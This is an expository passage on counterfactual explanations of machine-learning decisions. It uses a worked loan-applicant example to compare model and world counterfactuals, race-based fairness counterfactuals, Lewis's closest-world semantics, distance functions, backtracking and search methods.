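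In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real "6", many of the contrastive sets consisted of a single pixel near the edge of the image. The generator tended to leave grey pixels there, which real images rarely have, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) restore the comparison between two cases and state separately what the cases share. Their answer has three parts: θ, which is true of one case, θ′, which is true of the other, and a context χ, which is true of both. Together, θ and χ must guarantee the fact's property without the foil's, and θ′ and χ must guarantee the foil's without the fact's. They choose the answer with the shortest total length and break ties by choosing the longest context.

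For Anna and Ben, θ is an income of 30 and θ′ is an income of 42. Their four years in the job belong in the context, χ. Their debt of 10 is needed to guarantee Ben's approval but not Anna's refusal, so it could go in either θ′ or χ. The total is four either way if each stated value counts as one, and under the rule about context, the debt goes in χ. The context therefore makes explicit what is only implicit in Lipton's foil.

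Geibinger and colleagues pose two problems for a single case. The first is to find the shortest pair of similar reasons, one for the actual outcome and one for the alternative. The second is to find the smallest change to the case that would guarantee the alternative, and its solution matches a contrastive set of Ignatiev's kind with the fewest possible features. For Anna, income and years tie again, at one feature each.

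Among these formal treatments, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) criticize Lipton's condition most sharply, in *Rethinking Explanations*. They work with description logics, which are languages for storing general rules together with facts about individuals. In their example, a company hires qualified people who are AI experts, and anyone who publishes in a field of AI counts as an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified. Alice publishes in machine learning and got the job, while Bob publishes in mathematics and did not.

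Mahmood and colleagues translate the condition into two lists, one of the statements that imply Alice's hiring and one of the missing statements that would imply Bob's. One possible missing statement is that mathematics is a field of AI. Adding it would get Bob hired, but a reader can't see how unless the explanation also says that he publishes in mathematics. The list of missing statements leaves that out because it is already true. A plain comparison of the complete reasons also fails, because it counts "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" as differences when only the names differ.

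They therefore also require an explanation to separate what is true of the foil's case from what is only assumed, and to ignore statements that become identical when one name replaces the other. The answer for Bob is then that Alice publishes in machine learning and he does not.

Lipton's informal condition leads to that answer too, since Alice's publications in machine learning are a cause with no counterpart in Bob's history. The criticism applies mainly to the translation, in which the reasoner has to invent a way for Bob to be hired before it can identify what is missing. With the rule about names, Lipton's question about corresponding events does have a precise answer, at least for statements that either match or don't. The rule would pair Anna's debt of 10 with Ben's debt of 10, but not with a debt of 11.

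Mahmood and colleagues also cover cases where a missing statement contradicts what is already known. If nobody can be both a theorist and an AI expert, Bob can't simply add a paper on machine learning to his record, and the explanation must also list the facts about his work in mathematics that would have to be removed. The model accepts any combination of the three numbers on Anna's form, so the numbers can't conflict in this way, but the circumstances behind them can.

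## Deciding whether the counterfactual is about the model or the world

The lender could truthfully tell Anna that an income of £42,000 would have changed the model's output. The input (42, 10, 4), which lists her income, debt and years in the job, scores 40. But Anna could never have submitted that input, because she can earn more only by changing employer, which would reset her years in the job to zero.

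If she had taken a job that paid £42,000, E would be 1 and R would be 12 in the structural equations for her circumstances, so her income would be 42 and her years in the job would be 0. Her score would be 42 − 10 + 0 = 32, and the lender would still have refused her. With a debt of 10 and no years in the job, she would have needed an income of 50.

The statement "if your income had been £42,000, you would have got the loan" can be true or false, depending on whether it is about the model or the world. A model counterfactual is a claim about what the model would output for another input, while a world counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if the person's circumstances had been different. In lending, a world counterfactual may be about the lender's decision or about whether the applicant would repay, which is what the lender is trying to predict.

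Nobody can work out from the lender's formula whether Anna would repay a loan. Suppose she would repay if her income exceeded her debt by at least 25, however long she had been in her job.

| Change | Model's output for the altered input | Lender's decision if the change had really happened | Would Anna repay a loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 42, from a new post | 40, approve | 32, refuse | Yes (42 − 10 = 32) |
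| Income 50, from a new post | 48, approve | 40, approve | Yes (50 − 10 = 40) |
| Ten years in the job, from starting six years earlier on the same pay | 40, approve | 40, approve | No (30 − 10 = 20) |

With the £42,000 post, Anna could have repaid the loan but would still have been refused it, whereas six more years with her employer would have got her the loan without making her able to repay it.

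The structural equations give the refusal in the table's first row only if one intervenes on E, setting it to 1. Setting income to 42 directly replaces the equation for income and leaves E at 0, so Anna keeps her four years and the lender approves her. That intervention represents a pay rise from her present employer, which she cannot get. Anyone who infers from the higher income that she must have changed employer is reasoning backwards, in the way that Lewis and Lipton disagreed about.

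### What the model reading gains

Because a model counterfactual describes only the model, Wachter and colleagues conclude that one can state it without knowing any causal relationships in the world. The lender can therefore state one without a theory of how people change jobs.

The model reading is also the right one for one of Anna's purposes. If she already earned £42,000 and the lender's file wrongly listed £30,000, correcting the file would get her the loan. Her years would stay at four because she wouldn't be changing employer. Wachter and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they defended treating the features as independent.

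Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, object that small changes to a model's inputs do not translate into real-world interventions, because the features depend on one another. Their system, LEWIS, places the algorithm inside a causal model of the applicant, so its explanations can include a circumstance missing from the application form, such as Anna's change of employer. LEWIS attaches probabilities to its statements because some of the background factors are unknown. For example, an applicant called Maeve would have had a 28% probability of approval if her loan had been for furniture.

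The calculation behind such a figure has three steps, which Galhotra and colleagues take from Pearl. Suppose the lender doesn't know what rise a new employer would pay Anna, and considers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 equally likely. The first step is to update these probabilities using the known facts. They stay the same, because Anna's present record contains no information about another employer's pay. The second step is to set E to 1, and the third is to calculate the score for each possible rise. Only rises of 20 and 25 bring the score to 40 or more, so there is a 40% probability that changing employer would have got Anna the loan.

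The difficulty is knowing the equations. Galhotra and colleagues consider it impractical to require full knowledge of them, so they assume only a diagram of which variables affect which. They give conditions under which the probabilities can be calculated from past data, or at least limited to a range.

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, stress that data alone cannot settle a counterfactual question, because several structural causal models may fit the same observations and give very different answers. A lender's records might show that high earners tend to have spent fewer years in their jobs. This could be because people raise their pay by changing jobs, or because the best-paying firms are new and nobody has worked there for long. Both explanations fit the records, but only the first implies that Anna would lose her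 four years in her job if she earned more.

The choice is therefore between a claim the lender can verify and one that is closer to what Anna may want to know but rests on assumptions. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off in causal reasoning. Counterfactual questions require stronger assumptions than questions about correlations or interventions, and many of these assumptions cannot be tested directly.

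### When readers take the claim to be about the world

The usual wording, such as "You would have been offered a loan", doesn't help people tell the two readings apart because it doesn't mention a model. Wachter and colleagues introduce a counterfactual as a statement of "how the world would have to be different". They also suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual represents a realistic possible world. Doing this for Anna would require the equations that their method doesn't use.

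One of their medical examples is even easier to misread. They trained a network on data about women of Pima heritage to produce a risk score for diabetes, then generated statements about individual women. According to one statement, a woman's score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This supports a conclusion only about her score, but a patient could easily conclude that changing her insulin level would change her risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues accept that a doctor choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

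Experimental evidence indicates that people do draw the stronger conclusion. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

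The people who read counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors to try to raise his salary. They did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did, so greater trust in the system's predictions doesn't seem to explain the difference. Willingness to recommend an action is an indirect measure of causal belief, and the effect was small, but Tešić and Hahn replicated it with 271 people. The counterfactuals in both experiments were explicitly about what the AI system would have predicted, so naming the model is not enough to prevent the mistake.

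A warning worked better. Some participants in the second experiment read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Their recommendations fell to about the same level as those of people who had seen only a prediction.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found a similar tendency when they interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model. When an explanation lacked information that participants wanted, they often filled the gap with their own assumptions without noticing. Further explanations did not reliably correct this. In a later online study with 316 people, a chatbot that told users what an explanation could not support helped them recognise such errors, although none of the explanations in that study were counterfactuals. A lender that wants to avoid misleading Anna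 should therefore tell her that the £42,000 figure is based on her keeping her four years.

### From the model to the thing it predicts

A claim that is only about the model can still be causal in a clear sense. Lee and colleagues hold that structural causal models can describe AI systems as well as physical ones. In Anna's case, the lender's formula is a structural equation, with income, debt and years in the job as the direct causes of the score. The lender can set one of them to any value, hold the other two fixed and observe the result, and no hidden influence will distort it. Experiments on people rarely allow this much control. On this view, a model counterfactual is already a causal explanation of the model's output.

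The opposing view is that an explanation should also connect with the phenomenon the model predicts. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Examining the model can be enough to answer the first question but not the second, because the model may predict repayment well from features that correlate with repayment without causing it.

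*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) argues that changing a model's input, the procedure that produces counterfactuals, does not in general reveal a cause in real life. The effect on the model's output can reveal one under certain conditions, but unobserved variables are a particular danger. Suppose good health helps people both keep their jobs and repay their loans. Years in the job would then predict repayment, and a lender could sensibly award points for them. But keeping Anna in her job for longer wouldn't make her healthier, so it wouldn't make her more likely to repay.

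Tešić and Hahn mention two other ways the inference can fail. A feature may be an effect of the outcome, as renting a penthouse is an effect of a high salary. Training methods that keep models simple can also cause a model to leave out a real cause or give it too little weight, so a feature that makes no difference to the output may still matter in the world.

Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what needs explaining. The formula and Anna's inputs fully explain why the lender refused her, however badly the formula fits the world, but they don't explain why she is a poor risk. If she asks whether the lender is justified in counting her years in the job, it may be enough that long service predicts repayment, whatever the cause. Only a claim that longer service would have made her repay requires the full inference from the model to the world.

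### "If you had been white"

Two of the five statements that Wachter and colleagues generated for law students involve race. One student would have had an average predicted grade if their entrance exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and their race had been "white" instead of "black". The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so Wachter and colleagues forced it to choose 0 or 1.

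The statement is clear as a claim about the network, and it is evidence that the prediction depends on the entry for race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The statement is obscure as a claim about the student because it keeps her earlier grades unchanged, although they might have been different if she had grown up white.

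A well-known definition of fairness relies on counterfactuals about the world. Matt Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Their formula holds background factors fixed and lets whatever depends on race change with it. This avoids the artificial case of a student whose race changes while their grades stay the same, but it requires an intervention on race itself.

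Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what such an intervention would change. Their example is Nora, a Latina woman whose mortgage application an algorithm has rejected. "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" looks much like a statement about her income, but its meaning depends on what race is. They consider three views:

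- Essentialists regard race as a set of inherited biological traits. One could then imagine changing the trait and keeping the rest of Nora, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated.
- Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change.
- Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that one can't vary race in this sense apart from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose.

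They conclude that the counterfactual may work only on the discredited biological view. The weakest step in their argument is their case against the constructivist version. When a category exists because people treat one another in certain ways, it seems possible to ask what would have happened if people had treated Nora differently.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) give a more precise reason for doubt in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that social categories violate modularity, the assumption in structural causal models that one causal mechanism can be changed without changing the others, because many of the categories' supposed effects are part of what they are. For example, Sunday Mass and the Pope's authority help to constitute Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule, and are neither its causes nor its effects. An individual Catholic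 can stop going to Mass, but if all Catholics replaced it with a Saturday service at a temple, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Pearl's diagram has one path directly from sex to admission and another through the choice of department, so a researcher can hold the department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this difference is part of what sex means in our society, so removing it changes the category under study.

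They support this by comparing sex to attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this isn't the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. It would become that kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The diagram therefore separates sex from the facts that make sex discrimination objectionable.

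Defenders of the causal approach have two main replies. Pearl, along with Clark and Madelyn Glymour, argues that being unable to intervene on something is no reason to deny that it is a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that their objection isn't about practical difficulty, and give the example of water, which becomes a different substance if a hydrogen atom is removed. Kusner and colleagues reply that one can intervene on a particular aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that there is no agreed perception of race, so one would still have to specify what people perceive.

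None of these objections affects the model reading. Replacing a 1 with a 0 in a field called "race" is a well-defined change to an input, whatever race is, and the output either changes or doesn't. Whether a change in the output amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate question. The reply about perception also seems stronger than Kasirzadeh and Smart allow when the counterfactual concerns a particular decision-maker, because it then depends only on how that person classifies people, not on general agreement.

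Anna's lender does not record race, so "if you had been white" cannot be a counterfactual about the model in her case. Suppose she is black and her employer pays white staff in the same post £12,000 more. If it had paid her the same as them, her income would have been £42,000, she would have kept her four years, and the lender would have approved her. This counterfactual about the world requires no theory of race beyond knowing how one employer sorts its staff. It does not settle what Anna's schooling, career and debts would have been if she had been white, and on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account, nobody could find that out by changing a single variable.

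## Deciding what counts as the closest alternative

Many inputs would have got Anna the loan, and Wachter and colleagues prefer the one in the "closest possible world". They took the phrase from Lewis, who was comparing whole worlds, each with a history and laws of nature. A lender's computer instead compares rows of numbers, and the explanation Anna gets depends on how it compares them.

### Lewis's ranking of possible worlds

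*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) counts "if A were the case, C would be the case" as true if some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but not C. Roughly, this means that C holds in the closest worlds where A holds.

Lewis calls this only a skeleton because it doesn't say which similarities count, which he thinks depends on context. For example, he thinks it is right to say either that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together.

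Lewis works through an objection from Kit Fine to find the similarity relation behind ordinary counterfactuals. The statement "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But Lewis's analysis seems to make it false, because a world in which Nixon pressed the button and the signal failed looks much more like ours than a devastated world does.

Lewis assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic and compares four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. A "miracle" in one of these worlds is an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

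- In the first, everything matches actual history until shortly before the press. A few extra neurons then fire in Nixon's brain, a tiny miracle, and the holocaust follows.
- In the second, there are no miracles. Under deterministic laws, its whole past must then differ from ours.
- In the third, a second tiny miracle stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints, his memories and the click on the tape all remain.
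- In the fourth, a vast and varied miracle stops the signal and also removes every trace of the press.

Fine's statement comes out true if the first world is the closest. Lewis therefore ranks the respects of similarity in this order:

1. avoiding big, widespread miracles;
2. making the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly as large as possible;
3. avoiding even small, local miracles;
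4. approximate similarity in the facts, which has little or no importance.

The fourth world fails the first criterion, and the second world fails the second criterion. The third world needs an extra miracle and gains only an approximate match, which has almost no weight in the ranking. The ranking does not favour the past over the future. The past stays fixed because departing from actual history takes only one small miracle, whereas returning to it exactly would mean erasing countless scattered traces.

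The ranking also excludes reasoning from a changed present to a changed past, which Lewis calls backtracking and Lipton relies on. Lewis borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts that a conversation can make the second argument correct for a while. Normally, though, we assume that the quarrel still happened and that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

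Anna's case has the same structure. On Lewis's standard reading, if her income had been £42,000, a tiny miracle in a manager's brain would have got her a rise in her present job shortly before she applied. Someone who backtracks will assume that the higher income came from a new job, and with a new job she would have been refused. The statement that £42,000 would have got her the loan is therefore true of the world on Lewis's reading but false if one backtracks.

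### Three distances for Anna

A distance function compares the original input x with a changed input x′, one feature at a time. The L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the changes:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ|

Here k runs over the features. The squared L2 distance, or squared Euclidean distance, adds up their squares:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²

Wachter and colleagues recommend a weighted form of L1 as a first choice:

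d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, measures how much the feature varies in the data. It is the median of the distances between each person's value and the feature's median. For example, incomes of 20, 28, 36, 44 and 60 have a median of 36. Their distances from it are 16, 8, 0, 8 and 24, so the MAD is 8. If the highest income were 600 instead of 60, the MAD would still be 8, but the standard deviation would be much larger.

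Suppose the MADs among the lender's applicants are 8 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years in the job. Anna's actual input is (30, 10, 4). The table compares three inputs that would each have given her a score of exactly 40.

| Income, debt, years | L1 | Squared L2 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 10, 10) | 6 | 36 | 2 |
| (32, 8, 8) | 8 | 24 | 2.08 |
| (42, 10, 4) | 12 | 144 | 1.5 |

Each formula makes a different row the closest of all the inputs the lender would approve. Unweighted L1 selects ten years in the job because each year adds two points but only one unit of distance.

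Squared L2 spreads the change over all three features, because each further unit of change to the same feature adds more distance than the last. Let a be the rise in income, b the fall in debt and c the number of extra years. The task is to minimise a² + b² + c² while keeping a + b + 2c = 12. At the minimum, each change is proportional to the points that one unit of it adds, so a and b are equal and c is twice as large. That gives 6a = 12, so income rises by 2, debt falls by 2 and years rise by 4.

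Weighted L1 selects the higher income because twelve thousand pounds is 1.5 times the typical variation in income, while six years is twice the typical variation in years. Like unweighted L1, weighted L1 tends to leave most features unchanged. Wachter and colleagues chose it partly because a short list of changes is easier to understand.

Weighting also removes the effect of units. If the lender recorded time in the job in months, the six extra years would count as 72 units under unweighted L1, and ten years would no longer be the closest alternative. The MAD would also rise from 3 to 36, so the weighted distance would still be 2. But weighting makes the closest alternative depend on the other applicants. If their years in the job varied more, with a MAD of 5, six extra years would be only 1.2 away, and the lender would tell Anna about her years in the job instead of her income, even though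 nothing about her or the formula had changed.

### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. They trained their small network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, to predict law students' first-year average grades from their race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and entrance exam score (LSAT). They scaled the predictions so that 0 was average, then asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a prediction of 0.

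The third student was black (coded as 1 in the data) and had a GPA of 3.3, an LSAT of 28.0 and a predicted score of −0.77. The table lists her counterfactuals under three distances, first with race free to take any value and then with race restricted to 0 or 1.

| Distance | Race free (GPA, LSAT, race) | Race forced (GPA, LSAT, race) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
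| Squared L2, normalised | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| L1 weighted by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

GPAs normally go no higher than 4, so 5.3 is impossible. Another student's counterfactual GPA was 8.4, and a third student's was −1.6. This happens because GPAs cover a much smaller range than exam scores. Raising this student's GPA by 2.0 and her LSAT by 0.9, and changing her race, gives a squared distance of 4 + 0.81 + 1 = 5.81. Keeping her GPA the same, raising her LSAT by 5.5 and changing her race gives 30.25 + 1 = 31.25. The counterfactual with the impossible GPA therefore counts as much closer.

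Normalising by the standard deviation brought all the GPAs back into a normal range. The printed formula divides each squared difference by the standard deviation rather than its square, so the units do not cancel completely. Weighting L1 by the MAD gave similar answers with fewer changes and left all five GPAs unchanged. Wachter and colleagues used this version for the sentences they offer as explanations.

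Neither form of normalisation got rid of the fractional races. The MAD is also an awkward weight for a feature with two values, because if more than half of the students share one value, the MAD is zero and cannot be used as a divisor. The user then has to choose another weight for race, and that choice affects how readily race appears in the explanation.

Wachter and colleagues say, in discussing images, that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. The GPA of 5.3 was close to the original but impossible. A distance function measures only closeness, so the limits on what is possible have to come from another source.

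### Whether the two ideas are the same

Some logicians think the computer's closest row is Lewis's closest world. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) treats each possible row as a world and Lewis's similarity relation as a distance over the features. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines a counterfactual for classifiers with yes-or-no features, counting two rows as more similar the more feature values they share. The definition agrees with Lewis's because a counterfactual holds if its consequent is true in all the closest rows where its antecedent is true.

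*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) carries this over to explanations. It uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of features that differ, and includes every closest row with a different output. For Anna, the closest approved rows differ from hers in one feature, so the explanation would be "an income of at least £42,000, or at least ten years in the job". With the other distances, the lender has to choose between these two options. But the Hamming distance doesn't measure the size of a change, so an income of £42 million is as close to Anna's as one of £42,000.

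Lewis's own remarks lend this view some support. If his analysis leaves the similarity relation to be set by context, a distance between rows could be the right relation for talking about a lender's model.

The case against starts from Lewis's ranking of similarities. A row of data has no history, so two rows can't match exactly for a stretch of time and then diverge. It has no laws either. You can't tell from the row (42, 10, 4) whether Anna got a rise or a new job. L1 and L2 measure how nearly the numbers agree, which is approximate agreement in particular facts. Lewis ranks that kind of similarity last and may give it no weight at all.

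Lewis also starts with counterfactuals that we already accept, such as the one about Nixon, and looks for a similarity relation that makes them true. He warns against deciding first how similar two worlds are and then using the answer to judge counterfactuals. Someone who explains a model's decision, however, chooses a distance first and accepts whichever counterfactual is closest. People did reject the GPA of 5.3 and change the distance, which is closer to Lewis's method, but nobody has an equally clear intuition about whether Anna's income or her years should change.

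Lewis also differs in using closeness to determine whether a counterfactual is true. The three distances agree about that in Anna's case. Under all three, the closest row with an income of 42 is (42, 10, 4) and the closest row with ten years in the job is (30, 10, 10), and the lender approves both. The distances disagree only about how her inputs would have differed if the lender had approved her. For Lewis, this is a backtracking question, because the inputs came before the decision, and on his standard reading they would have been the same.

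The phrase therefore reflects a shared logical form, in which one searches outward from the actual case and stops at the nearest one that meets a condition. It doesn't imply a common standard of nearness, so Lewis's theory doesn't support any particular distance function. Wachter and colleagues claim less than the phrase suggests, setting aside the choice of distance between worlds because philosophers have long debated it without reaching a consensus.

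Later researchers often used closeness to judge whether an explanation was good. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) calls this perhaps the dominant approach in explainable AI, but notes that psychologists have not commonly treated a counterfactual's plausibility as the same thing as its similarity to the facts. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that choosing which worlds count as most similar has ethical consequences, which a theory of how people imagine alternatives cannot settle. The lender's choice between citing income and citing years of service is a small example, if the lender would rather not disclose that it rewards long service.

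### Keeping the laws and changing the background

Lewis's treatment of backtracking is disputed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) notes that most philosophers followed Lewis in keeping the past fixed and letting the laws be broken, and that Pearl's interventions do the same, since an intervention replaces one of the model's equations. Several philosophers, including Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer, have since argued for keeping the laws and changing the earlier conditions. The paper turns this alternative into a formal method for structural causal models and presents it as a complement to interventions.

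Their example of the difference is a firing squad. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman hadn't shot. Under an intervention, he disobeys or his rifle jams, but the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. Backtracking keeps every equation, so the first rifleman holds his fire only because the captain gave no signal, which means that the court gave no order. The second rifleman therefore doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

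Backtracking often has more than one solution. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate this with three equations:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

The U's are exogenous factors. If X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, then U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. Suppose Y had been 3. An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z = 3. Under backtracking, X and U₂ must add up to 3, which can happen in infinitely many ways. Raising only U₂ gives the same result as the intervention. Raising only U₁ gives X = 2 and Z = 4, and splitting the increase equally between U₁ and U₂ gives X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5.

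The first of these solutions reflects a general result. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that backtracking includes interventional counterfactuals as a special case whenever the observed variables uniquely determine the background factors.

Choosing among the solutions again requires a measure of closeness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues specify how probable each alternative background u* is, given the actual background u. One option makes this probability proportional to exp(−d(u*, u)), so that it falls as the distance d grows. The distance now compares the causes of the features, and the equations determine the features themselves. If changes in U₁ and U₂ are equally likely in the example, the equal split is the most probable solution. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) points out that only background factors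 upstream of the changed variable, here U₁ and U₂ but not U₃, can help bring about the change.

de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, find unrestricted backtracking too permissive, because any background factor may vary, including irrelevant ones. In their version, the modeller first chooses a scope, meaning the set of background factors that may differ, and all the others keep their actual values.

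Anna's equations illustrate how much the scope matters. Suppose a new employer would in fact pay her £12,000 more, and the date she started her present job is also a background factor. The question is how her inputs would have differed if the lender had approved her.

| Background factors that may differ | Smallest change that brings approval |
|---|---|
| Debt | None (the best score is 38) |
| Whether she changed employer | None (the score is 32) |
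| Whether she changed employer, and her debt | (42, 2, 0) |
| Whether she changed employer, and the pay on offer | (50, 10, 0) |
| When she started her present job | (30, 10, 10) |

Two of the three inputs that the distance formulas selected, (42, 10, 4) and (32, 8, 8), cannot occur under any scope, because Anna's income rises above 30 only if her years in the job fall to zero. The third, (30, 10, 10), requires her to have started the job six years earlier.

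De Aguas and Jullum tested the effect of scope on a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using 200 people for whom the model had predicted a lower income. When new values did not have to be close to the old ones, the average probability of reaching the higher prediction was 7.6% if only the background factor behind education could vary and 8.9% if every background factor could. Requiring the new values to stay close to the old ones lowered these figures to 3.2% and 5.1%. The data cannot determine how close the values should be, so de Aguas and Jullum recommend trying several settings. They took the causal diagram from earlier research rather than establishing it from the data.

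Backtracking needs less causal knowledge than intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking counterfactuals depend only on how the background factors determine the final values of the variables. A model in which X causes Y, one in which Y causes X, and one in which both have a common cause can all give the same backtracking counterfactuals. That makes these counterfactuals easier to estimate, but they can't show which variable causes which.

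People use both kinds of reasoning. In experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, which von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, and most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. "If your income had been £42,000, you would have got the loan" is about effects, so many readers will presumably imagine the higher income without changing anything else about the applicant. But other experiments suggest that people also consider how the change is most likely to have come about. Anna knows that only a new job would pay her £42,000, so she may well backtrack even if a stranger would not.

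Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that the method of Wachter and colleagues holds the other features fixed, so it neither backtracks nor intervenes on the applicant's circumstances. They recommend interventions for advice about what to do, and suggest backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. Backtracking suits Anna if she wants to know what kind of applicant she would have to have been, but less so if she suspects that the lender's file understates her income, because the corrected record could be (42, 10, 4), which no history consistent with her equations could have produced.

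## Searching for a counterfactual

Once someone has chosen a distance, finding Anna's closest counterfactual takes a few lines of algebra. With a large neural network, a program has to search for the closest counterfactual. This search is an optimisation problem, which means the program looks for the input that makes some quantity as small as possible.

### The 2017 objective

The quantity that Wachter and colleagues minimise is

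λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input x′, and y′ is the target output. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the person's actual values. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

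Anna's target score is 40. Under the weighted L1 distance, raising her score by one point adds 1/8 to the distance if the change is in income, 1/6 if it is in years in the job and 1/4 if it is in debt, so the search changes only her income. If a is the rise in income, the program minimises λ(12 − a)² + a/8. Setting the derivative to zero gives 12 − a = 1/(16λ), which is how far her score falls short of 40.

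| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 35.75 | 33.75 |
| 0.1 | 41.38 | 39.38 |
| 1 | 41.94 | 39.94 |
| 10 | 41.99 | 39.99 |

At λ = 0.005, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best option is to change nothing. From 0.01 on, each tenfold rise in λ divides the shortfall by ten, but the shortfall never reaches zero. The lender would still refuse Anna with the income in the last row, so it has to round up to £42,000 and run the model again to check.

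For a neural network, the program uses the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input rises. It changes the input in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the objective. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the weights instead of the input. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser that could train the network seemed to work equally well.

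Small steps can end at a local minimum, which is better than everything near it but not necessarily the best overall. Suppose the lender gave 20 extra points to applicants who had not yet completed a year in their job. With zero years, Anna would score 30 − 10 + 0 + 20 = 40. The distance would be 4/3, or about 1.33, which is less than the 1.5 for a higher income. But a search that starts from her four years would probably miss this, because losing one, two or three years only lowers her score. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting values and keep the best result, which makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

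Features that take only certain values need separate treatment. One method is to run the search once with each value fixed and keep the closest result, as was done for race, coded as 0 or 1, in the law-school data. This takes only two searches for one yes-or-no feature, but ten such features would need 1,024. For features with several categories, Karimi and colleagues describe an encoding that gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. The search must keep exactly one column at 1, because otherwise it could return an applicant who is both single and married.

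### What other searches need and guarantee

A gradient search needs access to the model's gradients, which outsiders rarely have. It is guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual only if the objective is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. The objective is convex for Anna's original formula but not for most neural networks.

Someone who knows all the model's parameters can search exactly with an integer program, which minimises the distance subject to I − D + 2Y ≥ 40, with some or all variables restricted to whole numbers. The required score is a hard limit instead of a penalty, so there is no λ and no shortfall. The solver divides the possible inputs into regions and discards any region that can't contain a closer solution than the best one so far. This search would find the bonus for new starters wherever it began.

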